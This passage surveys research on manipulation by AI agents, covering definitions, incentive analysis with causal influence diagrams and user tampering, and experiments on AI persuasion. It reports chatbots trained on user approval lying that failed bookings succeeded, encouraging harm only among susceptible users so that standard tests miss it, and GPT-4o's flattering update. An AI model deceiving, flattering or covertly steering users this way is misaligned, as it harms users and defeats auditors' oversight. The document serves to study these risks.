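*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) treats deception as a special case of manipulation. A manipulator can also use only true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes.

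Coercion leaves the victim's reasoning intact. For example, a buyer who gives in and pays to keep his job has reasoned correctly about bad options. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) defines coercion as threatening and imposing costs. By this definition, one agent can coerce another, because agents also have tasks to finish and tools they depend on.

Philosophers disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients choose an operation more often if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Defenders of nudges point out that the surgeon has to present the figure one way or the other. The entry replies that a man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, an agent has to list a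 buyer's options in some order, but that doesn't justify testing every order on a million buyers and using the one that makes them pay most.

There is no agreed definition of manipulation. If it must be hidden, guilt trips and nagging don't count, because their victims usually know what is going on. If every non-rational influence counts, so do graphic warnings about smoking. The philosopher Michael Klenk, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, holds that manipulators disregard whether their method reveals reasons to the other person. This fits a selling agent whose training rewards only completed sales. Oddly, though, such an agent would be manipulating buyers even when it told them something true and relevant, because it would have picked that fact only for its effect on sales.

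### Two accounts of manipulation by AI

According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), current frameworks can't reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation by agents. Two of the most developed attempts to do so differ in where they locate manipulation.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe it along four axes:

- incentive: changing a person's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or mental state raises the system's reward in training;
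- intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it has a mind;
- covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them;
- harm: the person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

They don't combine the four into a final definition, because each raises problems. Without intent, for example, a definition would cover an agent that tries random actions and once, by accident, does something covert, harmful and rewarding. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) use a definition that includes incentive, intent and covertness but not harm.

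The other account is by El-Sayed and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind. They call an AI system's output manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They separate process harm, damage to the person's ability to decide for themselves, from outcome harm, the bad results that follow. Manipulation always involves process harm, but the outcome may be good. An agent that frightens a smoker with invented symptoms has wronged him even if he quits and lives longer. Rational persuasion can also lead to outcome harm, as when someone follows good advice about nutritious food and serves that food to a child with an allergy nobody knew about.

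Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, based their tests on this distinction. They assess process harm by counting how often a model uses eight kinds of cue, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, and outcome harm by measuring changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. A developer can check for cues before release, but outcomes depend on the person. For example, advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

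An auditor can start applying the DeepMind account with only a transcript, but applying the four axes also requires knowing how the developer trained the system and what the system would have done in other circumstances. However, the DeepMind account is unclear on whether manipulation requires intent. The 2024 definition covers any output likely to have the relevant effect, while Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as "deliberately" getting around a person's capacity to reason. The 2024 wording is easier to apply to agents that learned a tactic by trial and error.

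### Four hard cases

Suppose a buyer's agent offers $60 for a keyboard and doesn't mention its owner's limit of $80. This can look like manipulation on all four axes. The agent earns reward for a low price, it planned the offer, the seller doesn't know about the $80, and he gets less than he could have. Yet few sellers would feel manipulated, because they know that buyers want a low price and have a limit they don't reveal. The agent is hiding a fact, whereas covertness concerns hidden influence. The DeepMind account is clearer here. The agent exploits no bias and misrepresents nothing by staying silent about the limit, so there is no process harm.

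If the seller asks for the limit and the agent answers "$60", the agent is deceiving the seller. This may not be wrong, since many people expect bluffing when they haggle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that trickery in games may not be wrong. An agent that had presented itself as an impartial adviser on prices would not have this defence, and it would mislead the seller even by staying silent.

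In the second case, a driverless car edges forward at a junction until a human driver gives way. The DeepMind definitions are for text that a system sends to its users, so they apply to the car's movement only by analogy. The driver can see the movement, but its meaning depends on what the car would do if he didn't yield. If the car has priority and is about to go, edging forward gives him accurate information and a reason to wait. If it would always brake, the movement is a bluff, which is deception. If it couldn't brake in time, he can only yield or crash, which is coercion. A video of one junction might look the same in all three situations. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the car's policy, or recordings of what it did when drivers refused to give way.

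A music service's agent might slowly steer a listener from many genres to one. She likes each song, so an auditor checking the recommendations one at a time would find nothing wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions allow persuasion in steps too small to notice, but their definition applies to outputs, and the problem here is the sequence of recommendations. The four axes are more useful because they cover the agent's training. A listener with narrow tastes is easier to predict, so the agent may well have an incentive to narrow them, and she is unlikely to notice the drift.

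Intent and harm are less clear. The agent may have learned to narrow people's tastes because doing so increases its reward, or it may repeat whatever a listener last enjoyed. Tastes also change without an agent's influence, and the listener may like the music more than before. Franklin and colleagues argue that rules on manipulation should cover preferences as well as behaviour, since a change in what people want may affect what they do only much later.

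A final case is an assistant that flatters only the people who respond to flattery. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalization itself, since good reasons also depend on the listener, but they note that it can make manipulation more effective. This assistant finds people with a particular weakness and exploits it. Its selectivity is also evidence of intent in the sense of the four axes, because its behaviour depends on the effect it has. The user can't see that the assistant judges the same work less favourably when someone else submits it.

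The assistant keeps praising users for as long as the ratings stay high. Good teachers also give more encouragement to the pupils who respond to it, but their praise is true and they stop if it no longer helps the pupil learn. Audits can easily miss the assistant's behaviour. If 3% of users respond to flattery, a random sample of 50 users has about a 22% chance of including none of them.

### How training can select influence nobody asked for

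None of these agents needs a designer who wanted it to manipulate people. The argument that it could happen anyway has three premises:

1. An agent's reward depends on how people respond.
2. The agent's actions can change how people respond.
3. Training selects whatever behaviour raises reward.

A training objective creates an incentive to influence if changing a person raises the agent's reward. Training can therefore select for influence that nobody asked for.

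The first premise plainly holds for agents that learn from clicks, sales or ratings. The usual objection, which is often correct, is that these responses reflect real benefit, since people finish songs they enjoy and give high ratings to advice that helped. Some systems are also meant to influence people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention systems that choose the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if they didn't change what students believe. But a rating reflects only what the person noticed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The model may then learn to sound authoritative even when it is wrong, because the raters were fooled too.

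Influence doesn't always take much skill, so the second premise can't be dismissed just because many agents seem too weak to change anyone. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which praise from a computer could improve people's view of the interaction. Even a small effect can be valuable to a deployer with millions of users. Carroll, Chan and colleagues accept that a system with little power over people will probably have little incentive to change them. But weak models may manipulate people even without an incentive, by imitating the manipulation in novels and other training text.

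Training doesn't always find the behaviour with the highest reward. It may have too little data or settle on a mediocre policy, so an agent can have an incentive to influence people and never act on it. Training can therefore select for influence, but it won't necessarily do so. This is less reassuring for future agents, because the improvements in training that make agents more useful also make them more likely to find whatever behaviour is rewarded most.

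A selling agent can learn to make buyers anxious without anyone intending it. Suppose it varies its messages at random, and training makes the ones that lead to sales more common. If messages that make buyers anxious sell more keyboards, the agent will send more of them, though neither it nor its developer planned this. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent would not call this manipulation, but the effect on buyers is the same. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also stress that talk of a system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

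### An example with ten rounds

The remaining objection is that many systems have short horizons, meaning that they count only immediate rewards and so gain nothing by changing people for later. Suppose the music agent deals with a listener for ten rounds. Serving her current tastes earns it 0.5 a round. It could instead spend the first round on changing her tastes, which earns 0, and then earn 0.8 in every later round. The totals depend on how many rounds the agent counts:

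| Rounds counted | Serve current tastes | Change tastes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

An agent does better by changing her tastes if it counts three or more rounds, but not if it counts only the present one. Over ten rounds, trying to change them is worthwhile even if the attempt fails four times out of five. If it succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves her tastes as they were, the expected total is 4.5 + 2.7q, which is more than the 5 from not trying as long as q is above 0.185.

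*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for simple cases in which a person can change once and not change back. If the agent can earn a higher average reward after the change than the best it can earn without it, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence the person. Here the averages are 0.8 and 0.5.

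A short horizon removes this incentive but can encourage other kinds of influence. Suppose a clickbait headline earns a news agent 0.6 instead of the usual 0.5, but loses the reader's trust, so that every later round earns 0.4. An agent that counts only one round chooses clickbait. Over ten rounds, starting with clickbait earns 4.2, while never using it earns 5, so an agent that counts all ten avoids clickbait at least until the last round, when losing trust no longer reduces later rewards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

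It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. A developer may train each version of the music agent on single rounds but keep whichever version has the best listening figures after a year. The year-long figures then influence which behaviour is kept, even though no version was trained on results beyond one round.

### Causal influence diagrams

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to find such incentives without working out the rewards. The diagrams have three types of node: decisions the agent makes, utilities it tries to maximize, and other variables, such as a person's opinions. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Any other arrow means that the first node directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop.

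In an example from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, a system chooses which posts to show a user and receives reward for clicks. The main paths are:

posts → clicks

posts → user's later opinions → clicks

The second path means that the system can raise its reward by way of the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. Let X be the user's opinions, let X_d be what they would be if the system made decision d, and let U be the system's utility. U_{X_d} is then its utility if the opinions were X_d but the system still showed the posts it actually chose. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

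E_{π*}[U_{X_d}] ≠ E_{π*}[U],

with both averages taken given what the system knows when it decides. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a path from the decision through X to a utility.

The ten-round example has a path of this kind, from the first song through the listener's later tastes to later rewards. If the agent counts only the first round's reward, the later rewards drop out of the diagram and the path ends at her tastes. The diagram can't show how strong the incentive is or whether it favors changing her tastes or leaving them alone. If changed tastes earned 0.4 a round instead of 0.8, the path would be the same, but the agent would do best to leave her tastes alone.

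This test also misses the short-sighted news agent. The reader's lost trust doesn't affect the one reward the agent optimizes, so it is only a side effect. Under the broader definition used by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, an objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy makes people change differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The clickbait agent's objective meets that definition.

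Designers can also use a diagram to find a remedy. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system then gets no reward for changing the user's opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies similar reasoning to "delicate state", the parts of a person's state that designers don't want an agent to have an incentive to control, such as moods or beliefs. Designers still have to decide which parts count as delicate, and for a tutor these can't include everything the pupil believes.

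### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, observe that a recommender has no direct access to people's preferences. In their example, two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she follows politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. The system has identical records for both students, although they would respond differently to an article about national politics. Their hidden interests affect what they click next, and the articles they see can change those interests.

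User tampering is learnable, in their terms, if the system can raise its expected reward by affecting these hidden interests. Whether a system actually does so requires a comparison. Let π be the policy it learned. Let π′ be the policy the same learning process would have produced in a world where its actions had no effect on the user's later preferences. The system exploits user tampering if there is some state s in which

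π(s) ≠ π′(s).

In the ten-round example, π changes the listener's tastes in the first round. If her tastes couldn't change, the same attempt would earn 0 in the first round and 0.5 in each of the other nine, or 4.5 in all, so π′ would serve her current tastes and earn 5. The two policies differ in the first round, so the agent exploits user tampering. An agent that counts only one round doesn't exploit it, because it behaves the same way whether or not her tastes can change.

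The definition gives stranger results for clickbait if the reader's trust counts among her preferences and opinions. The short-sighted news agent chooses clickbait whether or not it damages trust, so under the definition it isn't tampering, even though it destroys the reader's trust. The far-sighted agent holds back to preserve that trust, but if clickbait did no damage, it would use clickbait in every round and earn 6. Because its policies differ, the definition counts it as exploiting user tampering, although it treats the reader better. A difference in policies shows that an agent takes its effect on people into account, but not that the effect is bad for them.

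It is also hard to carry out. Nobody can train an agent on real people whose preferences don't respond to it, so π′ has to come from a simulator that may represent people wrongly. Two training runs can also produce different policies by chance, so a researcher would need several runs in each world.

User tampering differs from reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the function that assigns its reward. In user tampering, a recommender's reward function may count clicks exactly as its designers intended, but the recommender changes the user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most proposed remedies for reward tampering don't work for user tampering. These remedies require that the agent's observations not depend on the hidden quantity, but a recommender has to learn from clicks, which depend on the user's hidden preferences. They consider rewarding predicted clicks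 more promising but point to an unsolved problem. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, a system that relies on a model of her old preferences will keep showing her too little of it.

### Whose preferences count once they change

The same difficulty arises with agents that do exactly what people ask. In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some fast food, so it can't obey both. If its developer trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but that outcome might have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

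To make such conflicts precise, they let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind θ, which includes her beliefs, emotions and preferences. R_θ(s, a, s′) is how she would rate a move from state s to state s′ under action a if her state of mind were θ. Since the agent's actions can change θ, designers have to decide which θ to use to judge each step. If no single policy is best for every θ she could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", meaning that the mathematics alone can't determine what the agent should do.

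In the music listener example, changing her tastes scores 7.2, against 5 for leaving them alone, when each song is judged by the tastes she has in that round. If she would originally have rated each of the later songs at only 0.1, the same plan scores 0.9 against 5 by her original tastes. Even when the facts about the songs and the listener are agreed, which plan is better depends on whether we use her original or her current tastes.

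Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each:

| Whose judgement the agent serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Her early preferences may become locked in |
| The person as she would have become without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on that |
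| The person at each moment, provided the agent doesn't alter how she changes | The agent may have to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the agent is less capable |
| One version of her, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose |
| Every version of her, none of whom may be worse off than if the agent did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

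Recommenders trained on clicks by reinforcement learning come closest to serving the person as they are at each moment. The usual way of training language models on human ratings is closer to serving the person as they are at the end, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why models flatter people or hide information.

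An agent can change someone even when it serves the wishes they had at the start, which may seem the safest choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him one, however unhappy he is.

Asking people about their preferences only partly helps. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how much time they would like to spend on a service, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. But Alice would approve afterwards, because the assistant has already changed her mind about what she should eat. A service that earns money from people's time also has a reason not to act on what they said in advance.

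The most cautious objective, which protects every version of the person, requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. For a recommender, "nothing" could mean random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommendations or no service at all. Each would also change people in its own way, so the choice of baseline can determine whether the agent counts as having left someone worse off.

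## Experiments on agents that influence people

The music listener whose tastes an agent changed was fictional, but researchers have also tested agents on real people. Their experiments test whether an agent can change what people think or do, whether training produces such influence when nobody asked for it, whether such influence occurs in products people use, and whether the effects last.

Most of the experiments measure how much people's opinions changed. Good reasons and false claims can produce the same change, so this measure can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

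### Steering choices without words

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained software to steer people in a simple game. On each of 100 trials, a player chose the left or right square on a screen, then saw a smiling face if the choice had earned a reward and a sad face if it hadn't. The work had three steps:

1. The researchers took records of 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. They trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from the earlier choices and rewards.
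2. They trained a reinforcement learning agent against that network. Before each trial, the agent decided which squares would carry a reward, and it earned a reward of its own whenever the network chose the target square. The network stood in for people because the training took at least 100,000 steps.
3. They had 157 new people play against the trained agent. The network followed each player's choices and gave the agent a running summary of what that player had experienced.

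The agent had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so neither square was better overall. Yet people chose the target square on 70% of trials. The agent did this by putting the target's rewards on trials when the player was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to choose that square and so wouldn't see them.

Suppose the timing is perfect and a player chooses the target 70 times. They find a reward on 25 of those 70 tries (36%) and on none of their 30 tries at the other square, so it is reasonable for them to prefer the target given what they have seen. The agent misled the player by choosing the evidence, without impairing their reasoning, and the player had no way of noticing. The harm was small, because the player in this example would collect 25 rewards worth a cent each, the same as the average for someone who tosses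 a coin before each choice.

The agent depended on a good model of how people learn. When the researchers trained another agent against a standard learning algorithm and tested it on the network that imitated people, the network chose the target only 58% of the time. An agent built to steer people therefore benefits from records of their behaviour, which many deployers already hold.

The method also worked in two other games. In one, a test of response inhibition, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol but not when they saw a rare one. The agent controlled only the order of the symbols and had no information about the individual player, but people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

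The third experiment was a trust game with ten rounds. In each, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to the agent. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the agent decided how much to return. An agent trained to earn as much as possible made generous repayments at first, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments. The researchers trained a second agent to equalize the two players' total earnings, and it narrowed the gap. The same technique can thus produce an agent that exploits people or one that treats them fairly, depending on the training objective.

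These older experiments used small networks, and the players earned a few cents in an online game. Researchers have since turned to language models, which can influence people through conversation.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

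| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement after the coaching was too small to distinguish from chance.

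The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

The total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false. Giving someone 37 relevant facts looks like rational persuasion if the facts are true, but an AI that wins an argument with false claims is manipulating people under Google DeepMind's definition, because it misrepresents information. The opinion scale does not distinguish between the two.

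The fourth experiment measured how much people donated to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. After a written conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, which is a way of giving reasons. Because the experiment covered only written conversation, it can't show how the canvassers would have done on a doorstep.

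### Manipulative cues and their effects

To study manipulation rather than persuasion in general, Akbulut and colleagues also recorded how Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence people. Their experiments involved 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third of them read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal such as getting them to put more money into the riskier of two funds. In half of these conversations, the researchers instructed Gemini to use manipulative cues such as guilt or false urgency. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

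Gemini used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its responses when told to use them, and in 8.8% when given only its goal. Both figures come from the conversations about public policy, in which another language model counted the cues. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If cues were equally likely in every response, 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one without the instruction (1 − 0.912^5 ≈ 0.37). Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true share lower.

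Using more cues did not reliably make Gemini more effective. In the policy conversations, the version told to manipulate and the version given only a goal both outperformed the cards on three of the four measures, with no significant difference between the two versions. In finance, the version told to manipulate strengthened people's existing views more often, but it did not get significantly more people to change their minds or stake their bonus on the investment. It changed more minds than the goal-only version only in health.

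The kind of cue seemed to matter too. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where Gemini appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to be persuaded where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt or fear because someone was already resisting.

Both versions of Gemini in the study hid their goal, and the comparison was with cards that people read alone. No version openly argued its case with sound reasons, so the results can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of a good conversation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

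Results from one setting also transferred poorly to others. Gemini's effects were largest in finance and smallest in health, although the health cards were unusually convincing, which left Gemini less room to do better. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A deployer that tests a shopping agent on Americans therefore learns little about how a health agent will affect people in India.

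### Several agents pressing one person

A deployer could also try to increase its influence by using more agents. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed two topics, one of them self-driving cars, with one, three or five agents. The agents supported the person's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. Groups of every size presented the same arguments, so only the number of agents differed.

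On a six-point scale, people moved an average of 0.51 points towards three agents that disagreed with them, but 0.16 points away from a single agent. Five agents had no more effect than three. When the agents agreed with the person, however, five made the person's view more extreme than three did.

Reports of pressure to agree rose from 1 of 31 people with one agent to 4 of 33 with three and 6 of 30 with five. One participant compared the five agents to a "high school clique". People did not find the opposing arguments more convincing when more agents presented them, which suggests that the extra shift in opinion came from social pressure rather than from the arguments. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to isolating influence that bypasses reasoning. But each group had only about 30 people, and on one of the two topics the number of agents did not affect opinions.

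Following a majority can be rational when its members are independent. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, and with five advisers this rises to 84%. But if the five advisers are copies of one model and always give the same answer, their majority is still right only 70% of the time. A person who can't tell whether agents are independent may give their agreement far too much weight.

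*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied agreement among AI advisers meant to help people, not persuade them. In the main experiment, 260 people made 50 predictions each, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, and could change their answers after hearing from one, three or five advisers. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. People did not reliably rely more on larger panels, but they did rely more on unanimous ones. In the income task, people who disagreed with the majority of a three-adviser panel switched to the majority's answer 84% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 44% of the time when one adviser dissented.

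Deferring more to unanimous panels was partly sensible, because they were right more often. But when people had started with the right answer and the panel's majority was wrong, they kept their answer in 21% of cases if the panel was unanimous and in 60% if it was divided. A manipulator could exploit this by keeping dissenting agents out of the conversation.

An agent can also apply pressure by pretending to be on the person's side. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a second agent took the same position as the participant and then gave in to the persuader. Participants changed their attitudes more than when the second agent held out, and their acceptance rose noticeably at the turn where it gave in. The paper concludes that adding agents is not enough to persuade people, because the agents' roles matter. In a real sale, staging this change of mind would be deceptive because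 it presents a planned performance as evidence that the arguments are good.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports on mixed groups of people and agents that interacted in pairs over 40 rounds. People were less willing to adopt an expression from a partner they judged to be an AI, but less so in groups with a high proportion of agents. Together, these experiments suggest that a few agents can influence people more than one does, and that beyond a few, unanimity among the agents matters more than adding to their number.

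### What training on approval produces

In most of these experiments, researchers gave the agents a goal that involved influencing people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could produce manipulation that nobody had requested. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model with safety training. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely, and the process repeated.

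The chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all four settings:

- When users wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use or violence, it encouraged them.
- When a booking failed, it told users that it had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users expressed political views, it agreed strongly, however extreme the views were.

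At first, the researchers made all the simulated users reward such behaviour, which is unrealistic. They then repeated the harmful-support test with a population in which only 2% did so. The chatbot learned to identify these users from background information and encouraged only them, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

A small example shows why training can favour this. Suppose most users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while the susceptible 2% approve of honesty 20% of the time and encouragement 90% of the time. The average approval is:

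| Chatbot's behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 78.8% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for the susceptible 2% only | 80.2% |

Targeting wins by only 1.4 points. Its advantage would shrink if a smaller share of users were susceptible, but it would still win as long as that share was above zero.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot trained on them, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged people from making them, a form of manipulation that was harder to detect.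 Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't distinguish the chatbot that targeted 2% of users from the original model.

The same pattern appeared in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. However, all the users were simulated, and the researchers chose how these users would give feedback. The results show that models can learn through training to find and exploit people who reward harmful behaviour, but they don't show how many real people reward it. Williams and colleagues cite another 2024 study with human raters, in which training on their ratings taught models to mislead them about factual and coding questions.

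The experiments also provide little evidence about the long-term incentives in the ten-round example. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The chatbot learned to manipulate people for immediate approval, so a short horizon did not prevent manipulation.

### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

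The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier note, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

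Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on users' approval, which flattery increases. None of the tests required before release measured flattery directly.

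This is evidence that training can make a product more manipulative without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since OpenAI changed several things at once and its account doesn't include a test of each change separately. The company also didn't report whether the flattery altered anyone's beliefs or decisions. But the flattery could have reached a very large number of people, since OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

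### Eight weeks of covert argument

A deployer may also steer users on purpose. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler version of this in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for four weeks to get used to it, and then for eight more. The issue was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, which they chose because it can come up naturally and few people have firm views on it.

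One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the person's view whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers measured attitudes on a three-question scale and counted how many people supported a payment of $1,500 a month.

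| | Shift on the attitude scale (standard deviations) | Shift in support for the payment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The 1-point shift was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The shift on the attitude scale was barely significant.

Covert argument had few opportunities to work. The subject came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Those who did encounter it usually saw a passing mention, with the relevant sentences in a conversation totaling a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even after adjusting for people who never received the argument, the researchers estimated a shift of only 0.068 standard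 deviations.

The comparison also favours the open conversation because people answered the questions immediately after it, whereas some had last seen a covert argument weeks earlier. In an unplanned analysis of people who had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

The two methods differed in more than secrecy, so the results don't show that manipulation works less well than honest persuasion. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to talk with a chatbot about social media, which it secretly favoured. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a chatbot that gave a balanced view. Covert influence can evidently work better when people are already discussing the subject.

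For this reason, the main result is less reassuring about other agents. A political campaign has to wait for a chatbot's users to mention politics, but every buyer who writes to a selling agent is already discussing the sale.

The covert chatbot also had a commercial drawback. Its users rated it as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they didn't send significantly fewer messages during the study, so a deployer that tracked only usage might have missed their dissatisfaction. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

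### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people rated the policies a second time. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In Velez and colleagues' side experiment, the effect of the chatbot that favoured social media fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks.

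An agent that talks to someone every day could renew a fading effect, but there is little evidence about how well this works. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the covert effect grew from week to week. However, participants in the covert group averaged only two or three conversations in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, so the study barely tested constant repetition. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for covert arguments received more than twice as many as those with the fewest openings, but the arguments had no greater effect on them.

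Lasting influence on opinions may not matter much to a deployer that wants a single action. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another chance to donate, and the earlier conversation with the AI no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The charity still kept the original donations. Similarly, a selling agent only needs to keep a buyer convinced until he pays.

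## How far consent and human approval protect people

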